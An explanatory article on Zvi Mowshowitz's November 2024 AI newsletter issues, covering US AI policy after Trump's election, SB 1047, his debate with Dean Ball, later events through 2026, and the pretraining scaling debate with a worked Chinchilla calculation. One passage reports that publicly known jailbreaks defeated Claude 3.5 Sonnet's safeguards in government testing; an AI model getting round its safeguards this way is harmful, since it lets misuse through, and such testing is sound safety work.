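# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of November 2024: Trump's election, the scaling debate and the call for an AGI Manhattan Project

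## The newsletter and its four issues of November 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter with a long weekly roundup of news about artificial intelligence. Each numbered roundup collects the preceding days' announcements, papers, press reports and social media posts, together with his replies. The four issues of November 2024, AI #89 to AI #92, appeared in the month that Donald Trump won the US presidential election. That month, news organisations also reported that larger training runs were yielding less than AI companies had hoped, and a commission that advises Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all cognitive tasks.

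Mowshowitz came to AI from outside the field and has no post at an AI company or a university. Podcast notes on LanguaTalk introduce him as a Hall of Famer in the card game Magic: The Gathering. His reputation rests on how much he writes and how long he has kept at it. In the notes to *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution and his eleventh appearance on the show, the producers call him “the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle”.

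### How a roundup works

The sections of a roundup follow a fairly fixed order, from current uses of AI to the risk that it will kill people. “Language Models Offer Mundane Utility” lists everyday uses that worked, and “Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility” lists failures. Later sections include “They Took Our Jobs”, “The Quest for Sane Regulations” and “Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult”, which covers getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The issue ends with jokes, under “The Lighter Side”. Some titles express Mowshowitz's opinion of the news they cover. “The Mask Comes Off” covers OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and #89 introduced “The Quest for Insane Regulations”, where Mowshowitz wondered why adding that section had taken him almost two years.

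*AI #91* has twenty-six sections, and #92 takes about 44 minutes to read. Mowshowitz doesn't expect anyone to read everything, and in the table of contents he bolds the entries he thinks are most important. The posts are free on Substack and WordPress. He also puts them on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, where readers challenge them in the comments.

Much of the text is quoted from other people. A quoted post usually begins with its writer's name and a colon, but Mowshowitz's reply follows without a label, so a reader who skims could credit him with the view he is attacking. In #91 he quotes the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, who expects human judgement to keep a role in the last 5 to 15 per cent of certainty in a decision. Robbins writes of a “crucial gap between data and reality that no algorithm can quite bridge”. Mowshowitz replies “Skill issue”, gamers' slang for a failure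 that better play would cure. He argues that the feel of a neighbourhood or the noise in a restaurant breaks down into things an AI could look up or measure if its user asked. Other parts of the “last mile”, he says, are preferences that people would rather not state, such as a wish to hire attractive candidates. The audio edition distinguishes the speakers by giving each quoted person a separate synthetic voice, as its producer explained in a comment under Zvi's *AI #115: The Evil Applications Division*.

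Mowshowitz also edits what he quotes. He corrects typos, condenses, and moves paragraph breaks, mostly without marking the changes, and he tells readers to check the original where it matters. He also warns that he can't fully check facts at the speed he publishes. In #89, for example, he passed on the findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper by an MIT doctoral student. It reported that scientists at a large US firm discovered 44 per cent more materials with AI help, and that product innovation rose 17 per cent. From the second figure Mowshowitz estimated a gain of roughly 0.1 per cent a year for the economy. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data.

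### The outlook behind the posts

Mowshowitz takes seriously the existential risk from AI, which is the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. In #89 he wrote that a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome would justify far more expensive precautions than anyone was taking. But his position is not the most extreme in the debate. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he favoured monitoring, and ultimately regulating, the training of the very largest models. He would have welcomed a general pause in AI development, but he thought there was practically no chance of one within six months and had not joined the campaign group Pause AI. He also disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist best known for expecting superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person)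 to kill everyone, about whether only drastic proposals were worth making, because he thought small improvements in policy and research could raise the odds of a good outcome.

He is nonetheless an enthusiastic user of AI. While writing #89, he was building a browser extension to help with the newsletter, and he called Anthropic's model Claude a huge multiplier on his productivity. He had also just lost hours to a login error that Claude couldn't fix.

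On most other subjects he has the instincts of a free-market economist. He called the US government's request that a court make Google sell its Chrome browser "utter madness", and complained that Britain makes it impossible to build anything. The day before #92 came out, he published a long argument for repealing the Jones Act, the 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built vessels with American owners and crews.

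Some critics think the two halves don't fit together. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose views #91 discusses, attributes to both AI doomsters and accelerationists a “fundamentally pre-Hayekian understanding of knowledge”. Friedrich Hayek had argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and that markets combine it in a way no central planner can. Mowshowitz replied that Hayek was right because humans have little memory and computing power, think slowly, and can't be in two places at once. Large projects therefore require exchange among many people, which tends to benefit them. An AI that can be copied and sped up at will doesn't share those limits, so Hayek's conclusion may not apply to it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats that conclusion as a law of nature, but Cowen's doubt is strongest on how much scattered knowledge an AI could gather, which the reply doesn't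 settle.

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the bill that best fitted Mowshowitz's outlook. In its final form it applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care against catastrophes such as mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it picked out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

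Mowshowitz regarded SB 1047 as a light measure, mainly about transparency, and thought the veto would do lasting harm. He expected other states to turn to bad laws because they had no good one to copy, and he pointed to a Texas proposal that would burden ordinary uses of AI without regulating the training of dangerous systems. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, disliked the Texas proposal just as much but did not accept that passing one law prevents another. Two months after the veto, neither man had much evidence yet.

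### The four issues

The issues came out on successive Thursdays. **#89, “Trump Card”**, appeared on 7 November, two days after the election, and opened with what Trump's win might mean for AI policy. Its other large item was *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, a statement in which Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, warned that governments had about eighteen months to act. Anthropic wanted a law based on the safety policies some developers had already adopted voluntarily, which commit a company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable.

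To Mowshowitz this sounded like SB 1047, which Anthropic had supported only weakly a few months before. Anthropic said that the bill had lacked a critical mass of support and that a federal law would be better, though it conceded that Congress might not act in time. Mowshowitz called the first point “weak sauce”, because the bill had passed both houses, and read the statement as an unacknowledged apology. He was pleased anyway, and particularly liked its position that the law should neither favour nor penalise open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, but hold them to the same tests as other models.

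**#90, “The Wall”**, followed on 14 November and took its title from the press reports about scaling. It was put together quickly enough to include “there is no wall”, a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which *AI Quotation of the Year* (O'Toole, 2024) dates to 1:06 that morning.

The issue also covered Richard Ngo's resignation from OpenAI, where he had worked on AI forecasting and governance for three years. In his message to colleagues, Ngo gave no single reason, but he mentioned the recent departure of Miles Brundage, under whom he had worked, and unanswered questions about the previous twelve months that made it harder to trust that his work would do good. He wrote that OpenAI, whose mission was to make AGI succeed, seemed well on track to make it, but that he had come to see how hard it was to help it succeed, above all in preventing existential risks. Mowshowitz had thought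 of Ngo as the last prominent person at OpenAI who still spoke publicly about those risks. He applauded the decision but worried about who would now raise the subject inside the company.

**#91, "Deep Thinking"**, of 21 November, led with DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It came out about nine weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview and matched it on some mathematics benchmarks. Mowshowitz withheld judgment because so few people had tried the new model. The rest of the issue largely covered the commission's call for an AGI project and a set of policy proposals by Ball for the incoming administration, most of which Mowshowitz liked.

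**#92, "Behind the Curve"**, came out on Thanksgiving, 28 November. The title puns on The Curve, a conference in Berkeley whose organisers had hoped to bring people worried about AI together with people who want to speed it up. Mowshowitz enjoyed it but found fewer fierce opponents to argue with than he had hoped. He also played a war game, devised by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, about a sudden leap in AI capabilities in 2026. Mowshowitz played OpenAI, acting as he thought Altman would. Humanity survived, but only because a die roll had made the AIs benevolent. He was struck by how strongly every player felt pulled towards handing decisions to the AIs, since anyone who held back would lose to someone who didn't. A game is weak evidence about the real world, particularly when its author already expects a fast takeoff.

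### American AI policy before the election

The main federal measure on AI was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects from civil rights and skilled immigration to the government's own use of AI, but the most significant part for private companies was a reporting requirement. Any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the security around the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

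Ball described the order as an “everything bagel” of liberal causes. Mowshowitz thought it was mostly about reporting rules and state capacity, by which he means the government's ability to understand a problem and act on it competently. The order is long enough to support either reading, though Mowshowitz's fits better with what it required of AI developers. He did accept one complaint, from Jennifer Pahlka, a specialist in government technology. She feared that officials would apply the order's rules on public consultation so rigidly that agencies could hardly use AI at all, and in #92 he agreed that Trump should drop those rules.

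The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within days of the order and placed it inside NIST, the federal standards agency. AISI could test models and write guidance, but it could not block a release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major models before launch. #91 reports the results of one such test, which AISI and its British counterpart ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On tasks that involved improving another machine-learning system, the model achieved on average 57 per cent of the best human improvement, against 48 per cent for the best comparison model. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases.

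On 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before the vote, Biden also issued a national security memorandum. He directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, within limits, and made AISI the developers' main point of contact in government for voluntary safety testing. All of these measures depended on presidential authority and the companies' cooperation, because Congress had passed no law on frontier models and Newsom had vetoed California's bill.

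### The models of the day

Three models come up constantly in these issues. GPT-4o, from May 2024, was the standard model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June and upgraded in October, was Mowshowitz's first choice. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September, worked differently from the other two, and that difference is central to the month's argument about scaling.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict each next fragment of a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. In 2024 this phase took most of the computing power. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant through examples of good answers, people's ratings, or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and a reward strengthens whatever worked.

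Inference scaling happens after training and does not change the model's parameters. The model computes for longer on each question, usually by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The software developer Simon Willison describes this as “spending more tokens ‘reasoning’ about a problem”, where a token is a word or part of one. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason this way, and its accuracy on hard problems rose with the time it was given to reason.

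The advantage was still modest in daily use. Mowshowitz wrote in #89 that he rarely had a question for which o1-preview was the best tool. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave models seven AI research tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1-preview on five. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on FrontierMath, a new set of problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, and all six scored below 2 per cent.

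Many people in the field nevertheless expected AGI within a few years. The most influential statement of that view was *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. He expected the US government to take charge of the work in a national project, and urged it to secure the laboratories against spies and reach superintelligence before China.

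## What Trump's win was expected to mean for AI policy

When Mowshowitz wrote #89, two days after the election, Trump's only firm plan for AI was his promise to revoke the Biden order on his first day in office. Nobody knew what, if anything, would replace it.

Mowshowitz expected Trump to back whatever helped America build and stay ahead of China, including more electricity from almost any source. He doubted that Trump would give AI much attention, or that his administration would have the technical skill to act well. Trump had called AI “alarming” and talked of “super duper AI”, but Mowshowitz would have been astonished if Trump understood it beyond the level of a Hollywood film.

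The people around Trump therefore mattered more. J.D. Vance, the incoming vice president, supported open weights and detested large technology companies. In posts from March 2024, he had called left-wing bias one of the biggest risks of AI and open source the solution. At a Senate hearing, he had worried that rules passed under pressure from the leading companies would mostly protect those companies. Mowshowitz called Elon Musk a “double-edged sword”. He thought Musk understood existential risk and knew how badly governments can perform, but that many of his remedies were bad. Mowshowitz expected others to shut Musk out of real power, unless they cared so little about AI that they gave it to him as a consolation prize.

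Mowshowitz also noted that forecasters on Metaculus now saw a substantially higher risk of a conflict over Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would upset the other forecasts. No war had broken out by December 2026, though that is weak evidence about whether the risk had risen.

### The safety case for Trump

Some people argued that Trump's win was good for AI safety. The version Mowshowitz met most often was that staying ahead of China mattered more than caution, a position he thought Sam Altman was embracing. He compared it to the attitude of a monkey that wants to get the banana before another monkey does, and can't see why anyone would slow down to avoid poisoning it. His point was that getting the banana first is no use if it's poisoned, so a country has to both win and be careful, which he admitted isn't easy.

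A defender of racing could answer that only the leader can be careful, because a developer with rivals close behind will cut corners. That is reasonable, but it depends on the leader eventually giving up some of its lead to work on safety, which is harder when the government sees every delay as helping China.

Mowshowitz thought a better argument was that Trump and Vance could be decisive, had changed their minds before, and might do so again as the dangers became clearer. He suggested Trump might even do what Richard Nixon did in 1972, when Nixon's hard-line reputation let him open relations with China without looking weak.

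Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had made a much fuller case during the campaign. He addressed it to effective altruists, who try to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. He asked them to imagine casting the deciding vote, set aside their social circle's distaste for Trump, and compare only the likely consequences. Much of his argument was about innovation in general. He credited Operation Warp Speed, Trump's vaccine programme, with directly saving about 140,000 American lives, and cited an estimate that the drug-price controls passed under Biden would mean 135 fewer new drugs by 2039. He conceded that immigration was probably the hardest subject for his side.

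Hammond argued that because the risks of AGI were still mostly theoretical, a party that responds to organised interests would neglect them. No large group of voters or donors was suffering from them yet, whereas a party with an ideology could act on an idea alone. Following the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, he described the Democrats as a coalition of social groups and the Republicans as the party of an ideological movement. He expected Democrats to turn AI policy towards bias and discrimination, while unions and trial lawyers blocked the structural reforms that AI would require. He had taken part in the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, and reported that its members took AGI and its risks seriously. He also thought that if the first country to build AGI had even a modest chance of a decisive advantage, it was imperative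 that the country be the United States.

But an ideological party can also decide that safety is its opponents' cause, and Mowshowitz feared the Republicans would. Some on the right already treated all AI safety work as part of “woke AI”, their name for models trained to hold progressive opinions, and he thought that confusion would be “an existentially tragic mistake”.

### Repealing the order or replacing it

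Since repeal was certain, Mowshowitz argued in #90 that what Trump did next would be more informative than the repeal itself. If Trump repealed the order without replacing its core provisions, especially if he also dismantled AISI, things would look “rather grim”. A narrow new order that kept the reporting duties, AISI's main functions and some of the work on state capacity would be a great sign. If Trump left the old order alone, which was unlikely, it would presumably be because he was focused on other things.

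Mowshowitz saw AISI's fate as a test of Trump's approach to AI safety. If Trump closed AISI without a credible, similarly funded successor that could keep the testing agreements with developers, it would mean he had decided to oppose safety because Biden had supported it. Mowshowitz would have been content to see Trump order AISI to fight “woke AI”, as long as the rest of its work continued.

Mowshowitz saw immigration policy as a test of how much Trump really wanted America to win in AI. A crackdown on visas for highly skilled workers would mean Trump cared little about it. If Trump kept a campaign promise to give green cards to foreign graduates, Mowshowitz would have to revise his opinion radically in Trump's favour. He thought tariffs on the processors that run AI would be “rather deeply stupid”. These tests were useful to set in advance because outsiders could check them, but they were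 weakened by the fact that a president can restrict visas or tax imports for reasons unrelated to AI.

That week OpenAI took a blueprint for AI infrastructure to Washington. It proposed special economic zones for AI, a law to speed the building of power lines, and use of the US Navy's experience with nuclear reactors. To compete with China, it also proposed a North American alliance that might later expand to other countries, including Gulf states. Mowshowitz agreed with most of the blueprint, but not with including the Gulf states. He also complained that it contained no federal role in preventing catastrophe. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 on the ground that rules for frontier AI should be federal, and now a new president was about to revoke the main federal rules. OpenAI's choice of what to ask a new administration for, and the timing of the request, weaken the defense that a paper on infrastructure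 needn't cover safety.

### The argument with Dean Ball

Ball was a serious opponent of Mowshowitz, but the two agreed on a great deal. Both thought that policy should begin with transparency and state capacity, so that government could act later if it had to. According to *AI #91*, Ball wanted a new order that kept the reporting duties for frontier developers, large data centres and biological models, with a computing threshold that would rise over time. He would have kept AISI inside NIST as a technical body without regulatory powers. He also wanted to rewrite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide so broad that he expected states and courts to turn it into a requirement to guard against everything.

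Ball also proposed a federal transparency law. Frontier companies would have to publish a policy for managing risk as their models improved and a description of how they wanted those models to behave, and then keep the commitments they had made. Neither document would need government approval. Mowshowitz remarked that this was close to the core of SB 1047, which Ball had opposed, and asked what would happen if a company filed a policy that amounted to “lol”. Ball's law would have enforced only the commitments a company chose to make, so such a policy would have bound it to nothing.

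On liability, Ball wanted courts to presume that the user was responsible for misuse of a model, unless the user could show that the model had misbehaved in a way nobody could reasonably have expected. Mowshowitz thought this was fair for ordinary accidents, such as when an agent left running overnight wrecks its owner's computer. But he thought it didn't help when a model enabled a catastrophe that the user couldn't have caused alone, or when no user was in control.

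Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed mainly about whether to wait before giving anyone power to act on catastrophic risk. Ball expected AI to surpass people intellectually within a few years, and was more confident of this than Mowshowitz. But he saw the major risks as scientific and engineering problems, and thought that good governance depended on measuring what models could do. He thought nobody yet knew enough to impose controls on the models themselves. He also doubted that any set of laws could steer a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

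Mowshowitz agreed that transparency and better measurement were needed, but he argued that Ball's forecast undercut Ball's own conclusion. If such machines were only a few years away and legislatures were slow, the legal groundwork had to begin before the evidence was complete. He thought waiting was highly unlikely to lead to better choices. The two disagreed about whether governments would learn enough before time ran out, and both were guessing.

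They also still disagreed about whether the veto of SB 1047 would invite bad laws in states such as Texas. Mowshowitz believed it would and Ball did not, a dispute that events could test. Mowshowitz noticed that Ball feared even a non-binding statement of principles would turn into bureaucracy, yet gave no credit to the idea that a good document could spread in the same way. Ball may have had a reason for treating the two differently, since compliance rules create lawyers and consultants with an interest in keeping them, and the absence of rules creates no such group.

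Ball also wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Mowshowitz would have welcomed that if Congress itself dealt with the problem, but he objected to blocking state laws without replacing them.

### What became of the order and the institute

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration. Developers would no longer have to take certain safety and transparency measures, GZERO Media noted. Three days later he signed his own order, which committed the country to “global AI dominance” and contained no reporting duties. It also required his advisers to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025). Eric Gastfriend, who led an advocacy group for AI safeguards, told O'Brien and Parvini (2025) that the new order was a placeholder and that agencies had already frozen their work on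 the earlier policies. This was repeal without replacement, the bad result by the standard of #90, and Mowshowitz had written in *AI #91* that losing the reporting duties would be “pretty terrible”. In February Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future “by hand-wringing about safety”.

AISI did better. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping “safety”, but left it inside NIST and kept it as the companies' contact for voluntary testing. That was close to what Mowshowitz had said he would be happy with. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which Ball helped to write during four months at the White House, as he said on The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*). The plan encouraged open-weights models, as Vance's record had suggested it would. It also directed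 NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework.

The administration changed course in 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. A draft order would have given the government access to such models for up to 90 days before their release. Musk and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar, lobbied against it. Trump called off a planned signing because he thought the order too burdensome, and for several days he seemed to have abandoned it. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

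Under the new order, companies may submit models for a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. But in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, Mowshowitz called the system “de facto mandatory” because no leading developer would dare to refuse the president. He preferred it to nothing, but warned that officials could abuse it by delaying a release, demanding concessions, or choosing which companies got early access, and that the 30 days might shut out independent testers such as METR and Britain's AI institute.

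He wrote that SB 1047 and the frontier provisions of the Biden order had been the “easier and better way”, because their drafters had argued over clauses to prevent government abuse. He added, “That window is closed now.” Ball, by contrast, thought the order was a small to medium-sized mistake. He objected to secret thresholds, since most researchers would not know whether the rules covered the model they were training, and he asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Hammond was glad the order existed and thought the NSA should stay involved, but he wanted a civilian agency, CAISI, at the centre of the testing.

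This episode is the best evidence on the dispute about waiting, and it mostly supports Mowshowitz. The government did end up acting under pressure, with a hurried and secret system that Ball himself disliked. By then Ball had also changed his position. The Week's *AI* describes an article in which he and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to Biden, called for a requirement that independent experts audit developers' safety claims under government oversight. Ball could fairly say that waiting had served its purpose, because better knowledge had made such audits practical.

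Hammond's theory was less accurate. He expected an ideological party to anticipate a theoretical danger, but in office the party dismissed the danger until a model could do visible harm. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* concludes, more plausibly, that what the models could do mattered more than what their defenders wanted. Mowshowitz's hopeful scenario, in which events would change Trump's mind, was closer to what happened.

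The secrecy has continued. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had still not published the document on 10 September. CAISI has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The institute has therefore survived, which was the test in #90, but it is failing the one Mowshowitz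 set in June 2026, when he wrote that more secrecy, and a larger role for the NSA, should worry people more.

### Visas, chips and Musk

The result on skilled immigration was close to what Mowshowitz had feared. Trump did not introduce the green cards for graduates, and in September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 payment, initially for a year, on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. American technology companies rely on the H-1B more than on any other visa. His administration later replaced the random H-1B lottery with one that favours higher-paid applicants, which probably helps senior AI researchers and hurts recent graduates. In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to citizens of 75 countries.

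Tariffs affected chips less than other goods. Trump exempted semiconductors from the broad tariffs of April 2025. In January 2026 he put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted imports for American data centres, so it fell mainly on chips passing through the country to China. He had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China, a decision discussed in Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*. Mowshowitz had worried that Trump would handicap American developers by taxing their hardware, but he had not foreseen that Trump would let China buy better chips while aiming to “beat China”.

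His forecast about Musk was wrong at first but roughly right in the end on AI policy. Musk spent the opening months of 2025 in charge of cutting the federal workforce and had as much real power as anyone outside the cabinet. But Sacks got the AI brief, and Musk left the government in May and quarrelled publicly with Trump soon after. Since then Musk has mattered as an executive with access to the president. He helped delay the testing order but didn't stop it, and he was among the company heads whom Trump met in September 2026 before announcing a voluntary safety pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

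### State laws after SB 1047

The early draft of the Texas bill, which Mowshowitz and Ball both dreaded, would have made companies assess and manage the risk of discrimination whenever they used AI in important decisions, such as hiring or lending. The act that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 dropped most of those duties for private companies. It forbids people to build or deploy AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully, and an unequal outcome alone does not prove intent.

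In California, Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down and imposes no general duty of reasonable care, so it looks more like the transparency law Ball had proposed in November 2024 than like SB 1047. New York followed in December with a similar law, the RAISE Act.

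Ball's argument is stronger. Texas legislators had narrowed their bill by March 2025, about six months before SB 53 became law, so they dropped their worst ideas without a good law to copy. Mowshowitz was right that good laws spread, as New York showed, but the veto delayed that spread by about a year and didn't cause bad laws to spread instead. Mowshowitz could still argue that SB 53 is weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed, and that the year mattered.

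In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, with no federal safety rules in exchange, which was the kind of override Mowshowitz had objected to. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Mowshowitz had wrongly predicted in #90 that states' rights would not be a real source of conflict among Republicans. Republican governors and senators were among the ban's loudest opponents. That December Trump tried to override the states by executive order, setting up a task force at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The law professor Olivier Sylvain, interviewed that week in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025), predicted that the order itself would fail in court. Congress can override state laws, which a president cannot do by decree, but by early December 2026 it had still not passed a law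 on frontier models.

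## Whether larger training runs were yielding less

Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027, like many others, assumed that larger training runs would keep producing much better models. In the second week of November 2024, three news organisations reported that the gains were smaller than the companies had hoped.

### The reports and the denials

The Information was the first to report, on 9 November, that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion handled language better, but some OpenAI employees thought it was no more reliable than its predecessor at coding. OpenAI was therefore adding reasoning and other improvements after pretraining.

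Two days later Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and then left to start Safe Superintelligence, said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Few people had done more to promote scaling, and Mowshowitz thought the remark would be a big shift for Sutskever. But Sutskever also told Reuters that “scaling the right thing matters more now than ever.”

Bloomberg followed on 13 November with a report whose sources agreed that Orion was disappointing, especially at coding, and said that a new version of Gemini had fallen short of Google's expectations. They also said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but was holding it back because the improvement was too small to justify the cost.

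Google DeepMind told Bloomberg it was pleased with Gemini's progress. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, though Anthropic pointed the reporters to a five-hour podcast with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Within hours, Altman said “there is no wall.” Later that month Mark Chen, a senior vice president of research at OpenAI, also said there was no wall and that GPT-style scaling was doing fine alongside the methods behind o1.

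Altman and Chen had an obvious interest in saying so, and the reporters' sources were anonymous. Neither side published measurements, and for two years the companies kept private the figures that could have settled much of the argument.

### What the scaling law predicts

The simplest version of the claim that scaling had hit a wall was that each increase in computing power reduced a model's error by less than the one before. Researchers had known this for years and had a formula for it.

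They measure a pretrained model's error by its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence “I really like chocolate”. The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to “chocolate”. After doing this for every token in a long text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

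In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a scaling law to their losses. People usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by a model that is too small, and the third is the loss added by too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

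Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 5.9 × 10^23 in this case. Suppose a developer gets ten times as much compute and makes both the model and the data 3.16 times larger, then does the same again.

| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
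| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072. The second lowers it by only 0.051 and takes ten times as much extra compute. Each step removes about 29 per cent of the loss above E, so less remains for the next. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted some of the data and got rather different constants, but the gains also shrink with those.

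The law predicts diminishing returns. A large model with a higher loss than the formula gives would be evidence that the law had failed, but none of the November reports included a loss figure.

It is also hard to tell from a model's loss what it can do. A hundredfold increase in compute that lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81 raises the probability the model typically gives the correct next token from about 14 per cent to 16 per cent. That average gain is small, but it may come from the few tokens that matter, such as the last digit of a sum, because most tokens are either easy or unguessable. The formula doesn't predict whether the better model can write a working program.

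### Other things people called a wall

A model can perform exactly as the formula predicts and still disappoint the company that trained it. The reports about Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus mostly described this kind of disappointment. Both models were apparently better than their predecessors, but not by enough to justify their cost or to match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The disappointment had as much to do with expectations and prices as with deep learning.

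Another worry was that good text would run out. Alexander Doria, whom Mowshowitz quoted in #90, thought the web held not much more than five trillion good tokens after strict filtering and removing duplicates. Developers can train on the same tokens again, but each repetition helps less. By that estimate, the data runs out soon after the second row of the table. Epoch AI had put the total stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, so the date of the shortage depends heavily on how much of that text is worth training on.

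Chips do more calculations per second when each number takes fewer bits, and developers had moved from 32 bits to 16 and then towards 8. Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for work on running models at low numerical precision, argued that this source of speed was nearly exhausted. He praised a new paper which found that the more tokens a model trains on, the more precision it needs, and he argued that the field would soon turn from scaling to making better use of what it had. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, because people were always making such claims. His caution was right, since a month later DeepSeek published a large model that it had trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, and in 2025 Nvidia's researchers trained a smaller one in 4-bit on ten trillion tokens.

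Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, thought it was “pretty clear” that the scaling laws had hit a wall, because the gains are logarithmic. He said compute had grown 100 million times in ten years and might grow only a thousandfold in the next ten. Mowshowitz replied that this was a limit on the ability to scale, and left open whether scaling would work. By the Chinchilla formula, a thousandfold increase in compute would still remove about 65 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss, if developers could find the data.

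Will Depue of OpenAI joked that scaling had hit a wall, and that the wall was "100% evaluation saturation", meaning that models were running out of questions to get wrong. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, support his point. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4o 88.7. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93. Judged by MMLU, progress would have seemed nearly to stop after GPT-4, whether or not the models were still improving.

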